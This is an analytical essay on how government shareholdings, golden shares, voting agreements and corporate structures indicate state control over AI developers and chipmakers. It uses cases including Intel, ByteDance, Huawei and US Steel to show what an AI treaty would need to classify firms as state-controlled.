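# Government equity stakes, golden shares and party committees as indicators of state control over AI firms

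## Why a treaty would ask whether a state controls an AI firm

State control of a company is a government's ability to decide or block what the company does on important matters. Governments seek this control over firms that build AI models and the chips they run on by buying ordinary shares, holding shares with special rights, naming directors, and putting in money through investment funds. In China, the Communist Party also has organizations among a firm's staff. Some of these arrangements give a government real say over a firm while others give it almost none, and the size of the government's shareholding is a poor guide to how much say it has.

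Whether a state controls an AI firm becomes a practical question once governments negotiate a treaty on AI. If the treaty restricts the training of very powerful models but exempts government laboratories and the military, somebody has to decide which firms count as part of the government. The same question arises if the treaty makes each government answer for the developers it controls, though state control would then create a duty instead of removing one. Either clause is an owner-based exemption, meaning that it frees an AI developer from a duty, or places one on it, because of who owns or controls the developer. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI already makes roughly this distinction. Its duties apply directly to public authorities and to private firms acting for them, while governments have more latitude over the rest of the private sector.

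A government has a reason to claim a favoured laboratory as its own if state control brings an exemption. But if control makes the government responsible for the laboratory, that gives it a reason to insist that the laboratory is private, and perhaps to arrange the shareholdings so that it looks private. A treaty therefore cannot rely only on what a government says about whether it controls a laboratory.

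The size of a state's shareholding does not settle whether it controls a firm. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of Intel, the American chipmaker. Intel describes the holding as passive, with no board seat and no other governance or information rights. In April 2021 a company owned by three Chinese state entities took 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, Yang and Goh (2021) reported for Reuters. Beijing ByteDance Technology is part of ByteDance, the Chinese group behind TikTok, and holds some of the licences for Douyin, TikTok's counterpart in China. The 1% stake came with a right to one of three board seats, according to The Information, which broke the story.

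Huawei, which makes AI chips, computing clusters and models, has no declared state shareholder. Its *Corporate Fact Sheet* lists its owners as 169,054 employees and retired beneficiaries. Yet it has a party committee, the largest kind of Communist Party organization inside a firm. Jiang Xisheng, chief secretary of the board, told Swedish radio in an interview published by Huawei (2020) that the committee exists because Chinese law requires it and that it has no role in business decisions.

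Of the three companies, Intel has by far the largest percentage of state ownership, but the ByteDance company ranks first if the test is whether the state has someone present when directors make decisions. Where Huawei ranks depends largely on whether one believes Jiang.

Even the claim that Huawei has no state shareholder is disputed. Balding and Clarke point out in *Who Owns Huawei?* that a trade union committee holds about 99% of the Huawei holding company. Chinese trade unions belong to an official structure under Party leadership, so Balding and Clarke argue that the firm may in effect be state-owned if this committee works as Chinese unions generally do. Huawei rejects this and says that no government or other third party holds its shares or influences its decisions. Both sides accept that employees have a financial interest in the firm, but they disagree about what that interest lets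 employees decide.

### How a company is governed

A company is a legal person that owns its assets and signs its own contracts. Its shareholders do not run it. An ordinary share usually gives its holder part of any profit the company pays out and a vote at shareholders' meetings. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, which sets strategy and appoints the executives who run the business day to day.

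Huawei's governance structure is fairly standard, with some additions. According to Huawei's *Corporate Governance*, the shareholders' meeting decides on capital increases and profit distribution, and elects the board of directors and a supervisory board that oversees it. The 17 directors approve the strategic plan, the annual budget and the appointment or removal of senior managers.

Executives or the board make the decisions that matter for an AI treaty, such as whether to train a larger model, publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or let inspectors in. Shareholders at most companies will never vote on them. A government that owns shares therefore influences these decisions only indirectly, by helping to choose the directors, unless it has some further right.

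Two kinds of document can create such a right. One is the company's charter, or articles of association, which sets how many directors there are, who may appoint them and what majority a decision needs. Most decisions need a simple majority, but fundamental ones often need more. Under China's Company Law, shareholders with two-thirds of the votes must agree before a company can amend its articles or merge. A shareholder with slightly more than one-third of the votes can therefore block either step, but cannot pass a decision alone.

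The other document is a contract among shareholders, or between one shareholder and the company. It can add rights that the shares alone do not give, such as the power to name a director or block a sale, and it can also take rights away. The US government, for example, must generally vote its Intel shares as the company's board recommends, with exceptions listed in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). Outsiders can read those terms because American securities law requires listed companies to disclose important agreements. A privately held AI laboratory has no such general duty, and someone who knew only its list of shareholders could be quite wrong about who decides what.

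### Profit, votes and vetoes

People tend to use "owns 10%" to cover three separate things: the holder's share of the profit, its share of the votes, and whether it can veto a decision or appoint a director on its own authority. These often go together, but at several AI companies they do not.

MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, uses weighted voting, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Its founder, Yan Junjie, had 72.1% of the votes when the company listed on the stock market in January 2026. After a share sale that July, the entities through which he holds shares owned 22.7% of the company, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese AI firms by a corporate-data company. To illustrate how weighted voting works, suppose a founder holds 20 of a company's 100 shares. If each of those 20 shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one, the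 founder casts 200 of 280 votes, or about 71%, while collecting a fifth of the profit.

The commercial investors who joined DeepSeek's June 2026 funding round reportedly took units without votes, so they have little beyond a financial interest. A national AI fund took 0.28%, which WireScreen describes as the only outside stake with votes. That stake can't decide anything on its own, because the founder kept the other votes. It would matter if it came with a veto or a board seat, but WireScreen mentions neither.

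A veto works differently, because its holder needs no allies. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has nearly 0.59% of the company's capital but can veto certain decisions. Jiang, in the Huawei interview, likened this arrangement to the British monarchy. Nobody could infer the veto from the size of Ren's stake. A golden share gives a government similar rights. It is often a tiny stake or a single share, and it carries vetoes or appointment rights out of proportion to its size.

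The holder of a veto can block a company's decisions but cannot order it to train a model or hand over its weights. For a treaty, this may still be the form of control that matters most, because a government that can forbid an inspection can defeat the treaty without ever giving the firm an instruction. The right to appoint a director is weaker than a veto in that the other two directors on a board of three can outvote the government's choice, unless the charter requires them all to agree. But it is also broader, because that director reads the papers and hears the discussion on every subject that comes before the board, including those on which the government has no veto.

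### Holding companies, operating companies and contracts

Most large technology groups consist of several layers of companies, though this section has so far treated each group as a single company. Founders and investors own shares of the whole group through a holding company at the top. The operating companies below it hold the licences, employ the staff and run the services. In Chinese groups, the holding company is often in the Cayman Islands, with a Hong Kong company between it and the mainland business.

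A stake in a holding company is an indirect interest in every company beneath it, while a stake in an operating company covers only that company and whatever it owns. The Chinese state's 1% stake was in ByteDance's Chinese unit, not its holding company, as BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. It therefore gave the state no share of TikTok, as Euronews (2021) also reported.

A government stake low in the corporate structure can still be important. If the operating company employs the engineers, runs the computers and stores the weights, a veto there may be more useful to a government than a much larger shareholding in a Cayman Islands holding company. A treaty on AI development should probably focus first on whichever company does the development.

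In many Chinese groups the link between the layers is a set of contracts instead of shares. Chinese law bars or limits foreign ownership in some businesses, internet content services among them, but founders have wanted foreign investment and overseas listings all the same. Their lawyers' answer was the variable interest entity, or VIE, a name that comes from American accounting rules. It works like this:

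1. Chinese citizens, usually the founders, hold the shares of the licensed operating company.
2. The offshore holding company sets up its own subsidiary in China, which does not hold the restricted licences and so may be foreign-owned.
3. The operating company signs a contract to pay its profits to that subsidiary as service fees.
4. The operating company's shareholders sign over their votes to the subsidiary by power of attorney, pledge their shares to it and give it an option to buy them if the law ever allows.

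Foreign investors thus own shares in a holding company that has contracts with the business, but they own no part of the business itself. Accounting rules still let the holding company report the business's revenue as its own.

The VIE structure makes state control harder to measure. The founders may appear on the Chinese register as owners of 99% of an operating company, even though they have already signed away their votes. A state-linked fund that owns the other 1% need not sign the same contracts, and if it doesn't, it keeps its vote and any special rights it negotiated. The structure also depends on Chinese courts and regulators continuing to tolerate it, and Chinese companies listed in New York routinely warn investors of this risk. The state therefore has some leverage over every group that uses a VIE, whether or not it owns a share in the group.

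No single register covers the whole chain of ownership. WireScreen notes that the offshore holding company files nothing in China and that its register is generally closed to the public unless it lists, while the Chinese register is open but doesn't cover companies outside China. The structures are also changing. Under regulatory pressure, the model developer StepFun dismantled its two-layer structure in April 2026, and its rival Moonshot is reportedly considering doing the same.

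### False alarms and missed firms

A rule based on any indicator of state control can label a private firm state-controlled (a false alarm) or fail to identify a firm that the state controls (a missed firm).

A rule based only on the percentage of equity a government holds can easily produce false alarms. A 5% threshold would classify Intel as state-controlled because of a government stake that carries no board seat. A 10% threshold would not, because the stake is just under 10%, even though the government's influence is the same in both cases. The problem could soon affect more companies. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. If they did, a 5% rule would classify all of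 them as state-controlled.

The same rule would miss the ByteDance company, where the state had 1% and a director. It might also miss state money held indirectly. None of the thirteen direct shareholders in Moonshot's Beijing company is a government body, but WireScreen traced the funds and partnerships among them back to their own investors and found eighteen government bodies that together hold 18.1%. Moonshot is a much less clear example of a state-controlled firm that the rule would miss. Its founder holds 51.8%, while the largest of the eighteen, the national pension fund, holds 7.4%, and the smallest, a district office, holds 0.1%. These figures don't show that the eighteen vote together, or that they can vote at all on what Moonshot does, so it may be wrong to add up their stakes and call the firm state-controlled.

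Whether it is worse to misclassify a private developer as state-controlled or to overlook state control depends on the treaty clause. If the clause exempts state-controlled developers, a private laboratory misclassified as state-controlled escapes its duties. If the clause makes governments answer for the developers they control, a government can disown a laboratory it directs when that control goes undetected.

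A harder objection is that governments can pressure firms without holding any formal right in them. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) summarizes WIRED's reporting on court papers from a shareholder lawsuit, which include Intel's notes of a call in August 2025, before the company had agreed to the government's stake. According to the notes, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel not to think of the proposal as a negotiation, and said that rejecting it would have consequences the lawyer could not predict. Intel's lawyers dispute the shareholder's claim of extortion and argue that the board did negotiate and won better terms. On either account, the government's bargaining power came from grants and goodwill, since it did not yet have the shares.

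A list of shareholdings would not capture that kind of pressure. But counting it would make nearly every large AI firm state-controlled, because every government can regulate and tax the companies on its territory or withhold contracts from them. A rule that put all these firms in one class would be useless for an exemption. A treaty's test therefore has to be based on powers a government holds over one firm in particular, even though it will miss some influence.

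Each such power raises three questions. The first is what it permits (a share of profit, a vote, a seat or a veto) and which decisions of which company in the stack it covers. The second is whether the government has used it. Recorded use is strong evidence of control, but the absence of recorded use is weak evidence of independence, because a veto can shape a firm's plans without being invoked. The third is whether an outsider can see it. The voting terms of the Intel stake are in a public filing. In the ByteDance case, a corporate database listed the 1% holding and the new director's name, but the report that the deal gave the state a right to appoint that director came from two people with knowledge of the arrangement, as relayed by Euronews.

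## Ordinary government shareholdings in Intel and other US firms

Intel is a listed company, so the contract that made the US government its shareholder is public. The Commerce Department and Intel signed it on 22 August 2025, and President Trump also signed it. Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million new ordinary shares at $20.47 each (Intel, 2025), or about $8.9 billion in all.

The government bought the shares with money from existing programmes. About $5.7 billion came from grants that the Commerce Department had promised Intel in November 2024 under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories in the United States. The department agreed to pay these grants early. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a Defense Department programme which, according to CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*, aims to give the military a domestic supply chain.

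On the day Intel's directors approved the deal, Trump wrote that the United States had paid nothing for the shares, Stan reports. In a sense he was right, since Intel had already won the CHIPS Act grants. But the company still had to meet project milestones to collect them, so it gave up shares for money that might otherwise have come late or not at all.

The announcement put the government's stake at 9.9%, which is correct only if the new shares created by the deal are left out of the total. Intel had 4,377 million shares in late June 2025, according to its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), and the government's 433.3 million shares are 9.9% of that. With the new shares included, the stake is 9.0%.

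### Shares that do not yet vote

Commerce received only 274.6 million of the shares when the deal closed on 27 August 2025. Intel put the other 158.7 million in escrow and releases one to Commerce for every $20 it receives from the Secure Enclave programme. If the programme's payments end with shares still in escrow, Commerce gets half of them for free and Intel cancels the rest.

Under Intel's *Warrant and Common Stock Agreement* (2025), the Commerce Department has no vote, dividend or other right in a share until Intel releases it from escrow. Yet Intel's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), which shareholders receive before the annual meeting, lists the government as having sole voting power over all 433.3 million shares. According to a note under the table, this figure assumes the release of 149.4 million shares then in escrow. Without them, the government had about 283.9 million votes,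 so the table's figure alone overstates its votes by about half.

The stake as a percentage depends on which of these two numbers one uses, and also on what one divides it by:

| Total number of shares | All 433.3 million shares | Only shares with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding in March 2026 (5,021 million) | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Represented at the May 2026 meeting (3,972 million) | 10.9% | 7.1% |
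| Voting or abstaining on most proposals in May (3,230 million) | 13.4% | 8.8% |
| Outstanding after the August 2026 share issue (5,286 million) | 8.2% | 5.5% |

The 8.6% in the first row is slightly too high, because Intel leaves escrowed shares out of its count of shares outstanding. Including them in the count gives 8.4%, the figure in the proxy statement.

The percentages rise in the next two rows because many shareholders don't vote. Intel reported that 79% of its shares were represented at its May shareholder meeting. For 742 million of those shares, brokers had no instructions from their clients and could vote only on the choice of auditor, so fewer shares were voted on the other seven proposals.

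The last row includes the 242.1 million new shares that Intel agreed in August 2026 to sell at $95 each. It assumes that the government bought none of them, that 143 million of the government's shares were still in escrow, as in late June, and that Intel's share count had not otherwise changed since July.

The government's holding can be correctly reported as anywhere from 5.5% to 13.4% of Intel, depending on which shares are counted. A treaty with a 10% threshold would have to specify how to count shares, including whether to count those in escrow.

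### The warrant and the foundry

Commerce also received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each and expires in August 2030. These shares are the "additional 5%" in the announcement. That percentage is based on Intel's total shares after the deal, whereas the 9.9% is based on the total before it.

Commerce can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and outside customers, falls below 51%. Intel's directors could sell the foundry without asking Commerce, so the warrant is not a veto, but it would make the sale expensive. If Commerce exercised the warrant, Intel would owe it the difference between $20 and the recent market price on every share, and could choose to pay in cash or new shares.

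The warrant's cost to Intel depends on the share price. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) valued the government's 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion at the record close of 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. Those values imply share prices of roughly $141 and $55, at which the warrant would have cost Intel about $29 billion and $8.5 billion respectively.

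Either sum would strongly influence a board's decision to sell. The higher Intel's share price, the more it would cost the company to part with its foundry. If Intel paid in cash, the government would receive money but gain no additional votes.

Intel's July report describes the warrant as neither exercisable nor expected to become so. The warrant may be deterring Intel from selling the foundry, or Intel may have had no wish to sell it anyway, and Intel's filings don't show which.

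### A promise to vote with the board

Under the voting promise that goes with this passive stake, the Commerce Department must attend every shareholders' meeting, in person or by proxy, and vote for each director and proposal the board recommends and against any it does not. The department also must not help an outside investor collect shareholders' written consents in place of a meeting, unless the board recommends it.

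Commerce may vote as it likes in three situations:

1. The vote concerns an action, or a failure to act, by which Intel would breach the agreement or the warrant.
2. The vote seeks to reject, unwind or end Intel's relationship with the federal government, or otherwise to harm that relationship materially.
3. The outcome would materially harm Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrant.

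It also never has to vote in a way that would break the law.

The second exception is the broad one. It would probably cover a shareholder proposal to stop Intel from making chips for the military, and perhaps a merger that would disqualify Intel from doing so. The clause does not specify who decides whether an exception applies, and disputes under the contract go to federal courts in Washington. But the exception only lets Commerce vote as it chooses. With about 5.5% of the shares outstanding, Commerce would need many other shareholders to vote with it to block anything.

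The promise could also change, because Commerce may amend the agreement unilaterally as needed to comply with later changes in federal statutes. If Congress passed a law on how the department must vote its shares, Intel could not hold the department to the original terms. Intel warned its shareholders about this power and added that enforcing any contract against the government is uncertain.

### How much power a block of votes carries

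If Commerce had made no promise, one common measure of the power its shares would give it is the Shapley value. If shareholders join one side of a vote one at a time, in random order, the shareholder whose arrival gives that side its majority is pivotal. A shareholder's power is the probability of being pivotal.

Now let one large shareholder have a fraction *w* of the votes, with the rest spread among a great many small holders. The large holder is pivotal if the small holders who came first do not have a majority without it but do with it. They must therefore hold somewhere between ½ − *w* and ½ of all votes, a range of width *w*. Since the order is random, their total when the large holder arrives is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − *w*. The probability is therefore

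*w* / (1 − *w*), for *w* up to one half.

If one holder has 25% of the votes and small holders have the other 75%, the large holder is pivotal when the small holders ahead of it have between 25% and 50%. That is one third of the possible range of 0% to 75%, so a quarter of the votes gives a third of the power. A 9.9% block gives 11% of the power, a one-third block gives 50%, and a block of half the votes gives all of it. The formula's result is close to the plain percentage for small blocks, but the gap grows quickly above about 20%.

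The formula makes strong assumptions: everybody votes, a simple majority decides, there is no second large holder, and the small holders neither coordinate nor lean towards one side. Intel does not fit them well. Its proxy statement lists two large fund managers, Vanguard with 8.1% of the shares and BlackRock with 6.8%. Shareholders also mostly vote as the board recommends. The formula gives a rough idea of how much power a block of a given size gives its holder when the holder is free to use it.

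Outside the three exceptions, Commerce must vote its Intel shares with the board, so the shares give it no voting power of its own. They strengthen the board instead, which can count on those votes in any contest for control of the company.

An investor who wanted to replace Intel's directors would have to win a majority without the government's votes. If the government holds a fraction *w* of the votes, that takes ½ / (1 − *w*) of the rest. With the government's 8.8% in May 2026, the investor would need about 55% of the other votes instead of 50%. Shareholders who have sued over the deal argue, among other complaints, that the directors obtained a voting agreement for their own benefit. However the courts rule on that claim, the passive terms shift power within Intel to management.

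The May 2026 results fit the promise. Shareholders approved everything the board recommended and rejected the three proposals it opposed. One of those proposals asked for a report on Intel's exposure to China, which may well have interested the US government. It received 94.4 million votes, about a third of the number Commerce could cast, so Commerce cannot have voted all its shares in favor. However, this was only one meeting, and Commerce's 284 million shares could not have changed the result of any vote.

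### What the government gave up

Before Commerce became a shareholder in Intel, it could withhold grant money if the company missed a project's milestones, and it was entitled to part of a project's cash flow above certain thresholds. Intel reported that when the deal closed, the parties removed both provisions, workforce requirements that went beyond the law, and most of the other restrictions.

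Some restrictions on Intel remain. It cannot spend CHIPS Act money on dividends, share buybacks or facilities abroad. It faces limits on expanding its chip manufacturing in certain foreign countries and on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities. It also cannot transfer control of the company to prohibited buyers, including what the Act calls "foreign entities of concern". If Intel breaks these rules, the Commerce Department may be able to reclaim some or all of the money.

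The government gave up conditions on what Intel builds in exchange for shares that it must vote as Intel's board wishes, so its contractual power over the company probably fell when it became a shareholder. The limit on who may buy Intel is closer to a veto than anything attached to the shares, but it is in a grant agreement, so a survey of shareholdings would not show it.

### Influence without votes

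The Commerce Department has so far kept its Intel stake. It could not sell any shares until 27 August 2026, and can now sell them only through broadly syndicated offerings, which spread them among many buyers. A January 2026 filing, which could be mistaken for preparation for a sale, only moved the government's shares to a new registration statement, according to Intel. In November, Phillips still counted all 433.3 million shares as the government's.

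The deal's most visible effect has been on Intel's accounts. Intel must release the escrowed shares at $20 each whatever their market price, so it records a paper loss when its share price rises. In the second quarter of 2026 that loss was $12.5 billion, enough to turn an operating profit of $1.8 billion into a net loss of $10.8 billion.

Critics of the Intel deal worry mostly about government influence that isn't written into any contract. The US government now has a large stake in Intel, and it also writes the export rules for Intel's competitors, sets tariffs on their products and buys chips from all of these companies. Intel's potential customers know that the stake gives the government a financial reason to favour Intel.

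The court papers in the shareholder lawsuit give this worry some support. According to Stan, the Commerce Department lawyer who pressed Intel to accept the deal urged the company to consider what the administration's goodwill could be worth, for example in dealings with customers. Board minutes show that the directors found the economic terms unattractive as they stood, but they approved the deal two days later. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

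Intel warned shareholders that the government's stake, combined with its power over the laws affecting the company, might substantially limit future strategic transactions, partly by deterring other companies. It also noted that 76% of its 2024 revenue came from outside the United States, where having a state shareholder could subject it to foreign-subsidy rules. Companies tend to disclose even unlikely risks, so I would give these warnings little weight on their own.

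Defenders of the government's stake in Intel point to its terms. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the plan in August 2025 as turning grants into equity for taxpayers, without any role in governance. Formally, he has been right, since the government has no director on Intel's board and appears to have kept its promise on voting.

Intel's foundry sales to outside companies grew from $22 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $293 million a year later, as one would expect if Washington were steering customers to Intel. But these sales are still only about 5% of the foundry's revenue, and part of the increase may come from Altera, a chip business whose orders counted as internal until Intel sold a majority stake in it in September 2025. The growth could have occurred with or without government help.

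Even if the critics are right that the government brings Intel customers, this favouritism does not by itself give the government control over what Intel does. The government may gain that control later if Intel comes to depend on the favours, and a share register would not show when that happened.

### The wider portfolio

Intel is one of many US government holdings. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion by July 2026. Intel's $8.9 billion would make up a third of that total. The government publishes no single list of what it owns, so any such count is a reconstruction.

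The terms vary widely. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of convertible preferred shares in MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earths, and a warrant that together could give it about 15% of the company. It also guaranteed MP a minimum price for ten years and promised to ensure buyers for the output of a new magnet factory. These commitments give MP good reason to listen to the department, and the 15% stake adds little. The Energy Department took warrants for 5% of Lithium Americas, a mining company, and 5% of its main project while renegotiating a federal loan. In US Steel, by contrast, the government holds a golden share.

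The government has also signed or announced deals with firms closer to AI, including SandboxAQ, which builds AI models for science and security, and Extropic, a start-up designing a new type of AI chip. A running total of such deals can easily mix signed agreements with announced ones. In December 2025, for example, the Commerce Department announced up to $150 million for xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking, in return for equity, but the announcement was based on a non-binding letter of intent. Until the parties sign a final agreement and the company issues shares, the government owns no shares and has no votes. Even at Intel, where the parties signed the final contract within days, a third of the shares were still in escrow ten months later.

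The label "ordinary stake" is less informative for a start-up than for a listed company. Investors in young companies normally buy preferred shares, which often come with regular financial information and a say over selling the company or issuing new shares, though preferred shareholders usually exercise that say jointly. A government that bought on these standard terms would have more rights than it has at Intel, perhaps with a much smaller stake. A private start-up also would not generally have to publish the contract.

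### Stakes in AI developers

In 2026 the discussion moved from chipmakers to the companies that build the most powerful models. President Trump spoke in June about government stakes in these companies. Sam Altman has reportedly suggested 5% government stakes across the industry, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a larger public share. These are only proposals, and a percentage does not specify most of what determined the government's position at Intel: whether the shares vote, whether the holder must vote with the board, what information it receives, and which company in the group issues the shares.

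The formula above gives a free 5% block among many small holders 5.3% of the voting power. That figure is probably too high for the leading AI developers, because their ordinary shareholders do not choose most of the directors. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of the company that runs the business, and can remove its members, under a structure adopted in October 2025. Anthropic created a special class of shares that allows the trustees of a trust to elect a majority of its board. A government with 5% of the ordinary shares in either company would collect 5% of any dividends but have very little say in who runs it.

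A larger stake would not necessarily change this. Going from 5% to a third would raise the government's voting power from about 5% to 50% in a company with one vote per share and scattered owners. But a one-third stake might not let the government elect any directors if they answer to a foundation or a trust. Sanders's and Altman's proposals would bring the public very different amounts of money, but the size of the stakes alone does not show how much control either would bring.

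The worry with Intel is that the government will favour one company over its rivals. If the government held 5% of every leading American AI developer, it would have no reason to prefer one to another, but it would gain whenever the whole industry did. A treaty that limited the training of new models would then reduce the value of its shares. This would give the government a motive to resist such limits or enforce them loosely, even if it never voted its shares.

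## Golden shares in ByteDance, Alibaba and US Steel

The US government obtained vetoes on ten subjects at US Steel through a single share that carries no right to profit. Two months later, it put $8.9 billion into Intel and got no veto over the company's decisions.

To create a golden share, a company sets up a new class of shares, often with only one share in it. It then adds a clause to its charter that forbids certain actions without the holder's written consent. These must include changing the charter itself, because the ordinary shareholders could otherwise delete the veto. At US Steel, the Japanese company Nippon Steel could have done so alone, because it bought all the ordinary shares in June 2025.

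Owners accept golden shares when the government can refuse them something they want more, such as permission for a takeover or a licence to operate.

A veto in a charter is usually stronger than the same veto in a contract. A company that breaks a contract may have to pay damages, but the action generally stands. Under US Steel's charter, anything the company does without a required consent is void from the start, as The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* points out.

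The Shapley value, a measure of voting power, is the same for any golden share, whereas for an ordinary block of shares it depends on the block's size. Suppose a decision needs both a simple majority of many small shareholders and the golden shareholder's consent, and that all of them join the yes side in random order. The golden shareholder is pivotal if a majority of the small shareholders has already joined, which happens half the time. It therefore has 50% of the power over the listed subjects and none over anything else. An ordinary shareholder would need a third of all the votes to have as much power, though those votes could also help to pass a proposal.

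### From British privatization to Chinese media apps

The British government introduced golden shares in the 1980s to protect newly privatized companies from hostile foreign takeovers, according to Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. Other countries followed, including France, Italy, Germany and Brazil. The European Court of Justice later found some of these shares illegal because they restricted the free movement of capital without sufficient justification, and European governments began using them less.

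In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine but accepted Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies. It accepted them because Belgian ministers had to object within a fixed time and on stated grounds, and a court could review the objection.

China's golden shares also began as a way to sell state companies without giving up all control of them. In November 2013 the Communist Party's reform programme proposed trying out special management shares in important state-owned media companies. These would let the state bring in private investors and give up its majority while keeping a say in the company. *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a report by the corporate-data company Sayari, describes the aim as letting media groups grow with domestic and foreign investment while the government kept some control.

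The state ended up using special management shares mostly for the opposite purpose, to gain a say in private companies. These companies had built the biggest news and video apps, and the state had no majority in them to give up.

In 2016 China's media regulator advised state bodies taking golden shares to ask for at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a January 2023 Financial Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, added the shares to its rules for online news. The rules cover only providers that meet certain conditions and leave the details to later measures, although Sayari reads them as an order to every internet news provider. The public rules thus show that the system exists, but a company and its state investor work out the actual rights between themselves.

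### One percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology

WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology, a company founded in July 2019, bought the 1% ByteDance stake in April 2021 for 2 million yuan, or about $300,000. That month Beijing ByteDance Technology raised its registered capital, the amount its shareholders commit to pay in, from 10 million to 200 million yuan, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*. Two million yuan is 1% of the new total, so the state investors seem to have paid only face value for part of the company behind two of China's most popular apps. This suggests that neither side cared much about the money.

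Three state bodies own WangTouZhongWen. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC set up with the finance ministry, holds 40% through a subsidiary. A Beijing city investment group and a subsidiary of a state broadcaster hold 30% each. Both Reuters (2021) and the South China Morning Post worked from company records, but Reuters identified the broadcaster as China National Radio and the Post named China Central Television. The difference is minor because the two broadcasters have belonged to the same state media group since 2018.

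The look-through ownership is tiny. The internet fund has 0.4% of the ByteDance company, and the other two bodies have 0.3% each.

Beijing ByteDance Technology holds licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. The government's 1% stake is in this unit, not in TikTok or the parent company, which kept the other 99%. ByteDance told the Financial Times that the unit did not own, have visibility into or have input into the company's global operations.

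The rights attached to this 1% stake are better documented than those in the other Chinese cases because the Financial Times saw the unit's charter and bylaws. The documents confirm the state's right to one of the three board seats. The state's director must approve the appointment or dismissal of the editor-in-chief, who is the chief censor at a Chinese internet company. The director may also chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair. The director votes on strategy, mergers and executive pay, but the other two directors can outvote the state's director on at least some of these subjects.

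The state's 1% stake gives it one of the three directors, and each director has a third of the power on an ordinary majority vote. If choosing an editor takes a majority that includes the state's director, that director casts the deciding vote in four of the six orders in which the three could vote in favor, giving the state two thirds of the power.

ByteDance's published reply addressed the unit's reach and did not dispute the quoted clauses, so I would treat the editorial veto as established. The documents don't show how the state has used the veto, because they set out powers and contain no record of decisions.

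ByteDance did not announce the deal, which became widely known only in August 2021, about four months later. Weibo, China's counterpart to X, had sold 1% of its main Chinese company to a sister company of WangTouZhongWen in April 2020, with the same right to name one of three directors. Weibo reported this to the US securities regulator, as Reuters noted, because its shares were listed in New York. ByteDance was not listed and had no such duty, so outsiders had to wait for journalists to report the state's seat on its board.

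In 2022 ByteDance renamed the unit Douyin Information Service. Two people told the Financial Times that executives wanted to distance the Chinese business, and its state director, from the group's global products. Sayari suggests the change may also have been meant to hide the connection. Someone searching the register for "ByteDance" could now miss the state's best-known stake in the group.

### Alibaba's Guangzhou Lujiao and the stakes around it

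On 4 January 2023 a company owned by the China Internet Investment Fund took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, a subsidiary of the e-commerce group Alibaba. Sayari identifies the buyer as Online Investment Suicheng (Beijing) Technology and traces all of its ownership to the fund. Two people told the Financial Times that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wanted tighter control over content at Youku, Alibaba's video-streaming service, and UCWeb, its browser business. Guangzhou Lujiao also gained a director named Zhou Mo, who shares a name with a mid-level CAC official.

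The register shows the stake and the director, but the account of the stake's purpose comes from unnamed people, and the link to the CAC official rests on a matching name. No published charter or bylaws show whether the fund can veto an editor's appointment, and the news reports do not specify which licences Guangzhou Lujiao holds. The stake is in one subsidiary, so it gives the fund no shares in Alibaba's listed parent company.

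The missing terms may differ from ByteDance's, even though the 2016 guidance recommended a right to review content. In 2022 a Beijing city broadcaster took 1% of the main Chinese company of Kuaishou, a short-video firm. Kuaishou said that November that the broadcaster had no veto over its business, according to a Reuters report that Sayari cites. Kuaishou had a motive to say so, because it had shareholders to reassure. But if its statement was accurate, the 1% stake in Kuaishou came with quite different powers from the 1% stake in ByteDance.

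The state investor also varies. Someone close to Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, told the Financial Times in January 2023 that the company wanted an entity from its home city of Shenzhen to take the shares. Bilibili, a streaming service, hoped for one from Shanghai. Sayari found that in October 2023 a company that shares officers with the CAC fund's other investment vehicles bought into Tencent's subsidiary Shenzhen Yayue Technology, so Tencent apparently did not get the investor it wanted.

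These preferences suggest that executives saw different parts of the Chinese state as different shareholders. They thought a local government would make a better partner than the national internet regulator, presumably because it would want different things from them.

### Censorship, or a way into the whole company

Most of the evidence suggests that the Chinese golden shares are mainly a tool for controlling what people read and watch. The rules came from media and internet regulators. At ByteDance, the only unconditional veto in the quoted documents concerns the editor-in-chief. Predictions based on this view have also been accurate. In August 2021, investors and lawyers in China told The Information that the ByteDance stake was part of an effort to oversee all social media and news, and that Tencent, Alibaba and Kuaishou would probably be next. All three had sold similar stakes by the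 end of 2023.

Another reading is that the state started with content and can use the shares to influence the rest of a company's business. ByteDance's state director takes part in decisions about mergers and strategy, even if the other directors can prevail. Sayari warns that the government could extend the system to other industries. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing took the ByteDance stake in response to the first Trump administration's attempt to force a sale of TikTok, and wanted to secure control of the app's algorithm.

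The plan to take stakes in companies like ByteDance came before the dispute over TikTok, though the dispute may have sped up the ByteDance deal. When President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business in August 2020, WangTouZhongWen had existed for a year and its sister company had already bought into Weibo.

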